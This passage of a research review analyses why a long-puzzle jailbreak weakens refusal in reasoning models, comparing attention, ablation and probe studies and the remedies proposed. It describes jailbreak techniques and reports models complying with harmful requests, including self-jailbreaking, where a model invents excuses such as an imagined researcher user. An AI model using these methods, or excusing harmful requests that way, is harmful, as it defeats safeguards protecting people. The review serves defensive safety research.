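| Filler tokens (n) | Request's share (%) | Score the request's tokens would need for a 50% share |
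|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 47,000 | 2 | 6.8 |

In the last row, each request token still gets 20 times the weight of a filler token. The request's share falls only because there is much more filler, so this is crowding. A head could compensate by scoring the request higher. For a 50% share, it must score request tokens ln(n/50) above filler tokens. This margin grows slowly with n, so 47 times as much filler requires less than four extra points.

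*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves a more general version of this. If a fixed fraction of the other tokens score nearly as high as the relevant token, its weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. To prevent this, its lead in score has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes models' failures to find the right document in very large collections to this crowding, and studies remedies such as multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the length.

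The request can also lose attention without any extra text. If the 1,000 filler tokens scored 1 instead of 0, the request's share would fall from 50% to 27%. A puzzle the model is solving presumably scores higher than text it can ignore, so it would draw attention away from the request through higher scores, an effect separate from crowding.

### A ratio that crowding cannot change

Zhao and colleagues looked at the attention weights from the last token of the text. For each head in each layer, they calculated

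attention ratio = attention to the harmful tokens in the prompt / attention to the puzzle tokens in the prompt

The ratio fell from 0.190 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 after 4,000, so the request's share of the attention to these two parts of the prompt fell from 16.0% to 13.6%. The decline was strongest in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40. In a more detailed breakdown in the appendix, most of the decline is in layers 25 to 32, with the largest differences in layers 28 and 30.

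The ratio divides the attention on the request by the attention on the puzzle text and excludes attention on the model's own reasoning. Extra reasoning tokens reduce both shares by the same proportion, so they can't change the ratio by themselves. For example, if a head gives 3.8% of its attention to the request and 20% to the puzzle text, the ratio is 0.19. If more reasoning halves both shares, to 1.9% and 10%, the ratio is still 0.19. The measured fall in the ratio therefore means that the puzzle text's attention scores rose relative to the request's.

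This makes the ratio an odd match for the explanation it is meant to support. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues wrote that long reasoning leaves harmful tokens as only a small fraction of the context the model attends to. That describes crowding, which the ratio excludes by design. They found a fairly small shift instead. The ratio's fall from 0.190 to 0.158 is what would happen if the request's scores dropped by about 0.18 relative to the puzzle's. In the softmax example, crowding over the same range of lengths cuts the request's share from 50% to 20%. The total loss of attention in Qwen3-14B could therefore be much larger than the fall in the ratio, but it could be small if the heads that matter score the request highly enough.

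The shift itself might have little to do with solving a puzzle. In the experiments on the refusal component, the request came right after the puzzle, slightly closer to the end of the prompt. If the attention test used the same order, and heads attend more to nearby text, the request had an advantage that shrank as the reasoning grew. Suppose attention is inversely proportional to distance and the puzzle tokens are on average 300 tokens further back than the request. The request's advantage is then 1,300/1,000, or 1.30, after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and 4,300/4,000, or about 1.08, after 4,000. That 17% fall is as large as the one in Qwen3-14B. These figures are invented, so the match is no evidence that distance is the cause, but they show how easily distance could produce a change of this size. Putting the request before the puzzle would test the idea, because distance would then make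 the ratio rise as the reasoning grew.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the attention test only up to 4,000 tokens, compared with 47,000 for the refusal component, because they ran out of GPU memory. This limit looks avoidable, because calculating the ratio requires only the last token's attention weights. Software that records attention often stores a weight for every pair of tokens in every head, and Qwen3-14B has 1,600 heads (40 in each layer). At two bytes per weight, that takes about 51 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens and about 7 terabytes for 47,000. Storing only the last token's weights would take about 150 megabytes for 47,000 tokens.

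As with the refusal component, a low ratio may only mean that the model is still working on the puzzle. Zhao and colleagues partly address this with attention maps for ten jailbreak samples, which show that the first tokens of the harmful response attend mostly to the harmless reasoning and little to the harmful instruction. The start of the response is the right place to measure attention, and the maps, unlike the ratio, reflect crowding. However, most of the text in these samples is harmless reasoning, so the maps might look much the same for a long chain of thought that ends in a refusal. Maps of ten such refusals would have made the comparison far more useful.

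Other jailbreaks also reduce attention to the request, without any long reasoning. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, studied an attack that adds a 60-token suffix to a harmful request and optimises it over 2,000 steps. In Gemma 2 9B, median attention to the request across heads and layers fell from about 0.8 of its no-suffix level at the start of the optimisation to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length, so crowding can't explain the fall. They found the same pattern in three other chat models and with two other kinds of attack. Loss of attention to the request is therefore a plausible part of how the puzzle attack works, but it may be common to many successful jailbreaks rather than specific to long reasoning.

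### Removing attention heads

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether refusal depends on the heads whose attention shifts. They selected 60 heads, about 7% of those in layers 15 to 35, whose attention ratio fell as the reasoning got longer. When they removed these heads, the refusal component for harmful requests became almost the same as for harmless ones. Removing randomly chosen heads had a much smaller effect. Among the selected heads, those in layers 15 to 23 had more influence than the deeper ones. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the attack undermines a specific group of heads that are critical for safety.

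The main text gives the number of heads as 60, but the captions of the graphs that compare selected heads with random ones, and earlier heads with later ones, give it as 6. The captions are most likely missing a zero. If the number really was 6, the selected heads would be remarkably influential, but the control would be weak, because six heads chosen at random from 1,600 would seldom include any that mattered.

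*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets out what an experiment needs to show that particular heads matter, and Zhao and colleagues meet some of these requirements. The refusal component can take any value, so it can show partial effects that a count of refusals might miss. They also chose the heads by their attention rather than their effect on refusal, which makes the result less circular than if they had removed many heads one by one and kept those with the largest effects.

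The random control is harder to assess. Earlier heads had more influence than later ones, so a fair control would draw its random heads from the same layers as the selected heads. A random set may also include heads that push the model away from refusal, and removing those would partly cancel the effect of removing the others. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found such heads in other reasoning models.

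A programming mistake can also spoil these experiments. Each layer mixes the outputs of its heads, and a researcher who intervenes after the mixing removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. When *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared the faulty method with the correct one on a simple copying task, the measured effects of the heads had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Anyone who repeats the experiment on Qwen3-14B should rule out this mistake first.

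A larger gap is the lack of refusal rates in the published results, which concern the refusal component. Zhao and colleagues write that removing the heads sharply reduces refusals, but a change in the component need not change the model's answers. Studies of other models disagree about how removing heads affects behaviour. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that removing selected heads made two older chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, comply with many more harmful requests. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), removing up to 20 heads linked to safety reversed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each of three models.

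The attention ratio changed most in layers 25 to 32, but removing heads had the greatest effect in layers 15 to 23. Some mismatch is expected because removing an early head changes the input to every later layer. Still, the heads whose attention the puzzle changes most don't seem to be the ones refusal depends on most, which weakens the case that the puzzle reduces refusal by diverting attention.

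### Whether the puzzle works through these heads

The ablations are evidence that the selected heads carry information that the refusal component depends on. They don't show that a long puzzle weakens refusal by interfering with those heads, because the puzzle could weaken refusal in some other way while the heads work normally.

Removing a head is also different from diverting its attention. A removed head contributes nothing, while a diverted head still contributes information, but from other tokens. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, removing certain heads had almost no effect, but redirecting the attention of those same heads produced compliance. On Qwen3-14B, the puzzle lowered the average attention ratio by only about a sixth, so removing the heads is a far more drastic change than the one the puzzle caused in that test.

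Ablation usually shows what breaks a behaviour. Researchers can find what restores it by putting a missing part of the computation back, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends testing in both directions before claiming to have found a mechanism, but Zhao and colleagues have tested only with ablation.

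The missing test would start with a long puzzle trace after which the model complies with a harmful request in its original wording. Researchers would raise the selected heads' attention to the request back to the level measured after a short trace, let the model answer, and count the refusals. If the model refused again, the loss of attention would be an important part of the cause. If it still complied, the puzzle would have to work mainly in some other way.

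*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) describes a suitable method, which adjusts attention while the model generates text so that a chosen part of the prompt keeps a set share. Venkateswaran and Contractor used it to make models follow instructions more reliably. In the softmax example, adding about 3.8 to the request's scores would raise its share at 47,000 filler tokens from 2% back to 50%.

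Researchers would need to check that raising attention to a random part of the puzzle does not restore refusal, and that raising attention to a harmless request does not cause it. If either happens, the intervention may simply be disrupting the model. They should also try lowering attention to the request after a short puzzle to see whether the model starts to comply. Timing may also matter. In Kwon's test of a different jailbreak, restoring a harm signal in the first half of the response brought back far more refusals than restoring it in the second half.

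A simpler experiment, which needs no new tools, would compare the effect of removing these heads after 1,000 and 47,000 tokens of reasoning. If a long puzzle already keeps the heads from responding to the request, removing them should make less difference at 47,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues compared selected and random heads after 1,000 tokens, when the puzzle had presumably done little to weaken refusal. An equally large effect at 47,000 tokens would mean that the heads were still contributing to refusal.

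Hu and colleagues came closest to a restoration test with a defence they tried on their four chat models. It divides the attention scores for the prompt by a number below one, which widens the differences between them. In the softmax example, dividing by 0.5 doubles the request's score to 6 and raises its share of attention at 47,000 filler tokens from 2% to 30%. The defence cut the average success rate to 51% on a set of jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded before.

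The defence may not have worked by restoring attention to the request, though. It favours whichever tokens already score highest, and those could belong to the jailbreak text. Hu and colleagues point out that the model might then miss the harmful purpose and write something harmless about the surrounding text, which would lower the jailbreak's success rate without restoring refusal. They also didn't test reasoning models or long puzzles.

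### Instructions that models forget after reasoning

Reasoning can also make models overlook ordinary instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, compared models' answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, accuracy fell for 13 of 14 models when they reasoned first. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

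They then measured the average attention weight on the instruction's tokens while the model wrote its answer. In most cases it was lower after reasoning. The drop was larger on average when reasoning had made the answer worse, a pattern they show for two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Unlike the attention ratio, this measure can fall just because the reasoning takes up some of the weight. A drop in most cases is therefore unsurprising, and the larger drop for worsened answers is more interesting.

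Li and colleagues found almost no relation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on accuracy, although crowding should do more damage as the reasoning gets longer. Across the models and two benchmarks, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, so length explained at most about 3% of the variation. Reasoning about a word limit probably takes far fewer than 47,000 tokens, so a length effect could still appear in much longer chains.

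Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, did find an effect of length. Tingchen Fu, the first author, also co-wrote the puzzle attack paper. The researchers gave 23 reasoning models 420 mathematics problems with instructions about the form of the answer. Even the best model, Qwen3-14B, which Zhao and colleagues later examined, followed all the instructions for only 50.7% of the problems. In three models they studied more closely, longer reasoning was associated with worse instruction-following.

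Hard problems could explain that pattern, since they take longer to solve and may leave a model less able to keep track of instructions. To vary length directly, the researchers made a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue reasoning when it was about to stop. On a set of easy problems, it followed fewer instructions as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes from one very small model, and forcing a model to continue after it has solved a problem may confuse it in other ways.

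Fu, Gu and colleagues suggest that the growing distance between the instruction and the answer dilutes attention, but they didn't measure attention. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B followed all its instructions for 59.3% of the problems, up from 43.8%, while its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Something similar might work for refusal. But a second copy adds emphasis as well as shortening the distance, as did the repeated requests in Takehi and colleagues' experiments, so the gain doesn't prove that attention to the first copy had been diluted.

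Dilution is also harder to defend as an explanation for weakened refusal than for a missed word limit. A model can break a ban on commas and still write a good answer, but it can't fulfil a harmful request without using the content of that request. If every head stopped attending to the request, the model would be unable to carry out the task as well as unable to refuse it. To explain weakened refusal, dilution must therefore be selective, with the heads that support refusal attending less to the request while the heads that support the task continue attending to it. An average over heads can't show this. Researchers could look for it by identifying which heads the model needs to refuse and which it needs to carry out the task, then comparing how much attention each group gives the request as the puzzle gets longer.

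## Competing accounts of when refusal fails

According to the refusal dilution account, refusal fails because the signal for it fades over a long stretch of harmless reasoning. Other researchers have traced failed refusals to the last few tokens before the answer, the first sentence of the reasoning, the justifications a model generates while reasoning, or how it interprets the request. None of them tested long puzzles, so their findings are relevant to the puzzle attack only if the same things happen when a model generates thousands of tokens on an unrelated task.

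At least four of these studies use the same small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but they differ on when its refusal fails. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from what the researchers measured and which requests they used.

### A sudden drop before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes one token's activation h and estimates the probability that the model will refuse:

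refusal score = σ(⟨w, h⟩ + b)

Training sets the direction w and the number b, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe resembles the refusal component, except that its direction is chosen to best separate the training examples rather than computed as a difference between two averages.

The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples, a mix of refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. It classified more than 95% of the validation examples correctly. They then applied it to every token of the models' reasoning about harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score rose, levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned models, and then fell abruptly at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. They called this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little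 or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

The probe's steady scores before the cliff are hard to interpret. Every refusal in its training data followed a harmful request and every answer followed a harmless one, so the probe may have learned to detect harm instead of an inclination to refuse. If so, a model could score high even while working out how to fulfil a request it has recognised as harmful.

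To find the cause of the cliff, Yin and colleagues passed each attention head's output through the probe separately. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. Removing these "refusal suppression heads", about 3% of the total, cut attack success below 10%. Without intervention, two of the distilled models had complied with 31% to 32% of JailbreakBench requests.

The researchers used the probe to choose which heads to remove, so removing them was almost bound to raise the probe's score. The fall in compliance is better evidence, though some of it could still come from damage to the model, because a garbled answer isn't harmful. The researchers removed no more than 3% of heads when the models had to write text, because removing many can make the output collapse. They also warn that a model can partly compensate for missing heads.

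Refusal weakened when Zhao and colleagues removed certain heads from Qwen3-14B, so those heads had the opposite role. A model can contain both kinds of head, so neither ablation result is evidence against the other.

Yin and colleagues also cut the reasoning of two distilled models short and made them answer, which made the cliff smaller and the models refuse more often. Of these results, this is the closest to refusal dilution, but the reasoning was about the request, and the refusal score stayed high until the end instead of falling gradually.

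### A decision at the start

Yamaguchi and colleagues first showed that the chain of thought influences refusal, using five chains per prompt and five answers per chain. They then looked for the point where the outcome becomes fixed. They cut chains after each sentence, had the model continue ten times from each cut, and scored the answers. If continuations from the same cut lead to different outcomes, the decision is still open at that point.

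In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the disagreement disappeared early, often after one sentence. For one harmful prompt, the researchers compared two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning. Over 15 continuations each, the answers averaged 0.98 on StrongREJECT after one opening and 0.00 after the other. The same sentences had a similar effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the averages were 1.00 and 0.13, perhaps because both models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the disagreement shrank gradually over the whole chain.

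These results come from 32 prompts per model, which the researchers sampled from those where the chain mattered most. The standard deviation of a prompt's scores had to be at least 0.43 across all its answers and average at most 0.03 among answers that followed the same chain. If every score were 0 or 1, the first condition would require the model to comply in roughly a quarter to three quarters of its answers. The second would require answers that shared a chain to always agree, because a single exception among 25 answers would raise the average to 0.08.

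The selection therefore left out prompts that a model reliably refuses, which are the ones a jailbreak has to overcome. It also left out prompts where the outcome was still undecided when the reasoning ended. So the experiment shows that an opening sentence can settle the outcome, but not how often it does. The two models also differ in both size and training, so the contrast between them has no single obvious cause.

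Ri and colleagues found signs of an early decision in GPT-OSS-20B too. They trained a classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the activation at the first reasoning token. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95 across their four models, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance.

The two findings on GPT-OSS-20B can both be right. Ri and colleagues used all their prompts, many of which probably lead to the same outcome every time, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used only prompts with mixed outcomes. An early prediction can also be accurate even if the outcome could still change.

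Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, also locate the failure at the first generated token. They compared distilled reasoning models with chat models from the same families by projecting both onto refusal directions from the chat models and averaging the projections over all layers. The averages were broadly similar while the models processed a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's average fell sharply while the chat model's stayed high. Relative to the average size of the signal, the gap widened by 189% in the Llama-8B pair but only 20% in the Qwen-7B pair.

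The comparison isn't quite fair, because a chat model's first token is the start of a refusal, while a reasoning model usually starts with something like "Okay". The researchers note that the reasoning models began this way even when they later refused. The drop may therefore be a normal part of starting to reason, and can't by itself explain why a model refuses one request and fulfils another.

Their intervention is better evidence that the start matters. They made the reasoning begin with the word "Safety", or added the refusal direction at the first token instead:

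| Model | No intervention (%) | Starting with "Safety" (%) | Refusal direction added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.2 | 20.1 | 15.0 |

The figures are attack success rates on StrongREJECT requests. Adding the direction is the cleaner test, because the word gives the model something new to reason about. Both changes show that the outcome is easy to influence at the start, but it may be just as easy to influence later.

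### Different measurements of the same reasoning

*First Token Matters* reports that refusal collapses at the first token, while Yin and colleagues report that in the same two distilled models it rises gradually and then collapses at the end. Both findings can be true because they rest on different measurements. *First Token Matters* uses an average over all layers along directions taken from chat models, while Yin and colleagues use a classifier's output for the last layer only.

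Ri and colleagues found a third pattern when they measured how well activations separate chains that end in refusal from chains that end in compliance:

J = squared distance between the two groups' average activations / spread within the groups

J was high at the start of the reasoning, low in the middle and higher again at the end. This "refusal valley" is compatible with the steady refusal score that Yin and colleagues found, although the two look like opposites. If both groups of chains have a high refusal score halfway through, the score is steady but the difference between the groups, and so J, is small. J also depends on the spread of the activations, which may be large in the middle of a chain simply because the chains are discussing different things. If the spread quadruples and the distance between the groups stays the same, J falls to a quarter of its value without any loss of information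 about refusal.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured harm and refusal separately. They distinguished what attention adds to an activation from what the layer's other main component, the MLP, adds. (The MLP processes each token on its own, so it can't fetch information from other tokens.) To track harm, they trained classifiers on these additions. To track refusal, they took an activation, calculated the score it would give each word as the next token, and compared two groups of words:

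refusal evidence = log(sum of e^score over refusal words) − log(sum of e^score over compliance words)

They then recorded how much each component raised this number on harmful requests compared with harmless ones.

In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the classifiers could detect harm throughout the reasoning, though they did worse in the middle and recovered by the start of the answer. But the MLPs added little refusal evidence a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and then added a lot just before the answer. The median amount added at that point was 16.76, compared with 13.94 with reasoning switched off.

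Part of this delay comes from how refusal is measured. Halfway through a chain of thought, the next word is unlikely to be "Sorry" even if the model is certain to refuse in the end, so refusal evidence would be low either way.

In the models that Weng and colleagues studied, the harm signal normally weakened in the middle of reasoning and then recovered. This is a problem for the main evidence for refusal dilution, because its measurements stop at the end of the puzzle reasoning. The signal might also recover after the puzzle, although ordinary reasoning about a request is a much milder test than a long puzzle.

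The large role of the MLPs also suggests that studying only attention heads misses part of the mechanism. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their work, and it applies equally to the ablations on Qwen3-14B.

### Reasoning that supports refusal

A chain of thought can also make refusal more stable. Yang, Meier and colleagues took 100 JailbreakBench requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused and steered the model away from refusal by pushing its activations in the opposite direction while it ran. They also varied what happened to the reasoning.

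| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0 |
| Away from refusal | Original | 39 |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70 |
| Away from refusal | Written again under steering | 94 |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48 |

Under steering, the model complied with 39% of requests with its original reasoning in place and 70% without it, so the reasoning made the model harder to steer. A chain of thought written under steering was enough on its own to make the model comply with almost half the requests (last row). At least part of what decides refusal is therefore in the written reasoning, where it can affect later tokens.

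This suggests another way for a puzzle to weaken refusal. Thousands of tokens spent on a puzzle contain no discussion of harm, so the model might reach its answer without the support for refusal that its reasoning normally provides. No signal would have to fade, and a short puzzle would weaken refusal as much as a long one if the model went straight from the puzzle to its answer.

The experiment can't show whether losing that support is enough to cause compliance, because the main results don't include a run with neither reasoning nor steering. *SafeChain* suggests that it isn't, since the DeepSeek-R1 models it tested were safest when they skipped reasoning altogether.

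Yang, Meier and colleagues tested only one model, and steering worked better at some layers than at others. They acknowledge that they didn't establish which parts of the reasoning cause refusal. The model's chains of thought tended to include ethical reasons when it refused and to omit them under steering, but the researchers checked this only informally.

Surprisingly, the unsteered model refused all 100 requests. On JailbreakBench, the same model complied with 32% of requests in Yin and colleagues' experiments and 45% in *First Token Matters*. Differences in prompts, sampling or judges could explain this, and percentages from these studies aren't directly comparable.

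### Self-jailbreaking

Sometimes a model reasons its way to compliance without any attack. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that developers had trained further on mathematics or programming. Before this training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, and afterwards with 60% to 95%. In 20% to 60% of the failures, the chain of thought included at least one sentence that excused the request, for instance by assuming, with no support in the prompt, that the user was a researcher or a novelist.

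The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning. When asked to classify the requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

Yong and Bach then tested whether the excuses affected the model's internal signals. They used 102 hand-labelled cases and two directions, one for perceived harmfulness and one for compliance. After an excusing sentence, perceived harmfulness fell by 2.9 on average and compliance rose by 3.1. They then went back to the point just before the sentence and had the model rewrite it until it no longer excused the request. With the rewritten sentence, perceived harmfulness rose by 0.1 and compliance fell by 0.2, both within the margin of error. Pushing perceived harmfulness back up after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

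This is unusually good causal evidence because the two versions share the same prompt and all the earlier reasoning. It also shows that intervening well into the reasoning can restore refusal, so interventions aren't limited to the first token. But a model that makes an excuse in its reasoning doesn't always comply. After the researchers added some safety examples to one model's training, about 37% of its safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the reasoning.

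*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in reasoning, distinguishes two patterns. In the first, the reasoning identifies a request as harmful but overrides the objection. In the second, it makes a case that the request is harmless. The fall in perceived harmfulness suggests that self-jailbreaking often moves from recognising harm towards the second pattern.

This can happen without long reasoning, since Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning length at 500 tokens. More reasoning about a request may still give a model more chances to justify complying, which would explain the s1-32B pilot. s1-32B is from the same family as several models Yong and Bach tested, and its longer reasoning was about the request. They offer the same explanation for the *SafeChain* result, since a model that skips reasoning can't use it to justify complying.

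Self-jailbreaking explains the puzzle attack less well, because reasoning about a puzzle doesn't produce a justification for complying with the request. The puzzle could still provide one if it makes the request look like part of an exercise, but that effect would come from how the prompt presents the request and would have little to do with length.

### Requests the model doesn't recognise as harmful

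If the model doesn't recognise the reworded request as harmful, there is no strong refusal signal for a long puzzle to dilute.

Researchers considered this kind of explanation for jailbreaks well before the puzzle attack. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four chat models. The effective ones lowered a signal for harmfulness in most of the models, but the size of the drop had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak worked, so failure to recognise harm seemed to be only a partial explanation.

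Jiachen Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at two different tokens. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse.

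To test the difference, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if the request could and "No" otherwise, which reverses the usual link between harm and negative replies. Pushing a harmless request along the harm direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", even though the same push can make a model refuse. A model's judgement of harm can therefore change independently of its inclination to refuse.

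Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, applied this distinction to successful jailbreaks of three kinds, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The puzzle attack rewords the request and hides it in another task, so it resembles the last two kinds, both of which suppress the harm signal. Chua and colleagues didn't test the puzzle attack or any reasoning model, so this is only an analogy.

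In the middle row, the model complied even though the refusal signal was present, which is a problem for anyone who relies on that signal alone. This result also conflicts with the researchers' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

The harm signal returned while the model was writing its harmful answer, strongly for the first two kinds of jailbreak and moderately for the third. So a model can fail to detect harm in a request but still detect it in its own answer, after it has started to comply.

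Better training on explicit requests doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with extra safety training. Both gave only safe responses when the harmful request was explicit. When they had to infer it from scattered pieces, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

In the length experiment of Zhao and colleagues, the refusal component fell although the wording stayed the same, so failure to recognise harm can't explain that result. But long reasoning could weaken the refusal signal somewhat while rewording produces most of the attack's successes. This explanation fits the current evidence at least as well as refusal dilution alone.

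### Predictions for a long puzzle

Most of the predictions in this table are extrapolations, because the rival studies didn't involve long puzzles. The last column assumes a model that reliably refuses the original request when there is no puzzle.

| Account | When the signal changes | Effect of a longer puzzle | Original request after a long puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal dilution | Refusal signal fades during the puzzle and is still weak at the answer | More compliance | Often succeeds |
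| Refusal cliff | Refusal signal stays high, then drops as the reasoning closes | Little, unless the puzzle makes the drop larger | Usually refused, since such models show little or no cliff |
| Early decision | Outcome is largely settled by the start of the reasoning | Little | Refused, unless the puzzle changes how the reasoning starts |
| Reasoning supports refusal | Refusal is weaker if the reasoning never discusses harm | Little, once the puzzle has replaced that discussion | Refused if the model considers the harm before answering |
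| Self-jailbreaking | Harm signal falls after an excuse | Little, because the extra reasoning isn't about the request | Succeeds only if the model finds an excuse |
| Failure to recognise harm | Harm signal is weak from the start | None | Refused |

The last column is the easiest to test because it requires no access to the model's internals. Researchers could put the original request after short and long puzzles of similar difficulty and count how often the model refuses. If it still refused nearly every time after a long puzzle, refusal dilution couldn't explain the attack's success on that model, however far the refusal component fell. If refusals became much rarer as the puzzle grew, failure to recognise harm would not be enough to explain the attack's success.

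To tell the other accounts apart, researchers would have to measure harm and refusal separately, for both the original request and a reworded one. They would need to measure harm at the last token of the request, where later reasoning can't change the activation. If the harm signal there were strong for the original request but weak for the reworded one, that would suggest the model failed to recognize the reworded request as harmful.

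Measuring the refusal signal at two more points, just before the tokens that close the reasoning and just before the answer, would distinguish dilution from a cliff. Dilution would fit a signal that is weak at both points after a long puzzle but strong at both after a short one, while a cliff would fit a signal that is strong at the first point and weak at the second. Testing for self-jailbreaking would require tracking the harm signal sentence by sentence once the model turns from the puzzle to the request, as Yong and Bach did for requests without a puzzle.

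## Deployed models and tested remedies

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues attacked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. None of these companies appears to have responded publicly to the attack. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article about it, *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, includes no comment from any company.

Anthropic may well have known about the attack before publication, since one of the paper's five authors listed Anthropic as an affiliation. Companies can fix a weakness without announcing it, so the lack of an announced fix is not evidence that their models are still vulnerable.

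### Newer models

No one seems to have published a success rate for the puzzle attack on a model released in 2026. A system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model, could include the attack in its results for a broader category of jailbreaks. The rates above 90% come from 2025 models and don't show how well the attack works on their successors, which have different training and may have different filters.

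Some of the closest figures come from Fu and colleagues, who tested harmful requests hidden whole or in pieces in text from books. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not fulfil the request. The figures for pieces are averages over three ways of splitting the request.

| Model | Whole request, 64,000 tokens of text (%) | Pieces, no added text (%) | Pieces, 64,000 tokens of text (%) |
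|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 6 |

The puzzle attack also disguises the request, so the results for requests split into pieces are more relevant to it than those for whole requests. Long text made a large difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small one to GPT-5.2. But the models only had to read the text, not solve anything, and all four date from late 2025.

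*ADVERSA* (2026) tested slightly newer models in conversations where an automated attacker could try repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in two of five conversations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each complied in one of five. With so few conversations, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 12% to 77% for Claude and from 4% to 62% for the other two. The attacker model also refused to attack Gemini on three turns, which made Gemini look safer. None of the four successes involved a puzzle, and three came in the first round, without a long conversation.

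### One user's report

In 2026, a forum user described a case closer to the puzzle attack. Late in 2025, the user had given a consumer preview of Gemini 3 Pro several rounds of complex puzzles, and the model then wrote instructions for attacking a university website. The enterprise version did not.

If the account is accurate, a deployed model complied at least once after puzzles. The account can't show how often this happens, partly because people are more likely to post about a success than a failure. It also can't show that the puzzles were responsible, because there was no matching attempt without them.

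The difference between the two versions is just as hard to interpret. The enterprise version may have had stricter filters or different settings, but chance could also explain it. If both versions complied 30% of the time and the user tried each once, there would be a 21% chance that the consumer version complied and the enterprise version refused.

The user later logged a 25-turn test and counted nine jailbreaks (36%). That test used flattery and gradual escalation instead of puzzles, so it isn't evidence about the puzzle attack. All 25 turns were also in one conversation, where each answer influenced the next, so the 36% isn't comparable with a success rate over separate requests.

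The user reports that in seven of the nine failures, the model identified the problem in its reasoning before its answer went wrong. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* describes the same pattern in a controlled study of long conversations. It labels the reasoning and the answer separately at every turn, because a test that scores only the final answer can miss an earlier failure. If the pattern is common, monitoring the reasoning could catch some failures before the user sees an answer.

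### Remedies without tests

Zhao and colleagues propose monitoring the refusal signal across layers, penalising its decline, and keeping the model's attention on harmful parts of the prompt however long the reasoning gets. Nolan reports that early tests of a similar defence restored safety without harming ordinary performance, but the main text of the paper contains no such test.

Monitoring the refusal component would take little extra computation, since the model already calculates the activations. Deciding when to raise an alarm is harder. The component is normally low for a harmless puzzle, so the alarm would have to detect a fall from a higher value. It would miss a request disguised so well that the component never rises. Yang, Meier and colleagues found that part of a model's refusal depends on the written reasoning, and a monitor that tracks only one direction could also miss that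 part.

A penalty would have to apply during training. For a harmful request, developers could add a term such as

penalty = λ × max(0, R at the end of the prompt − R before the answer)

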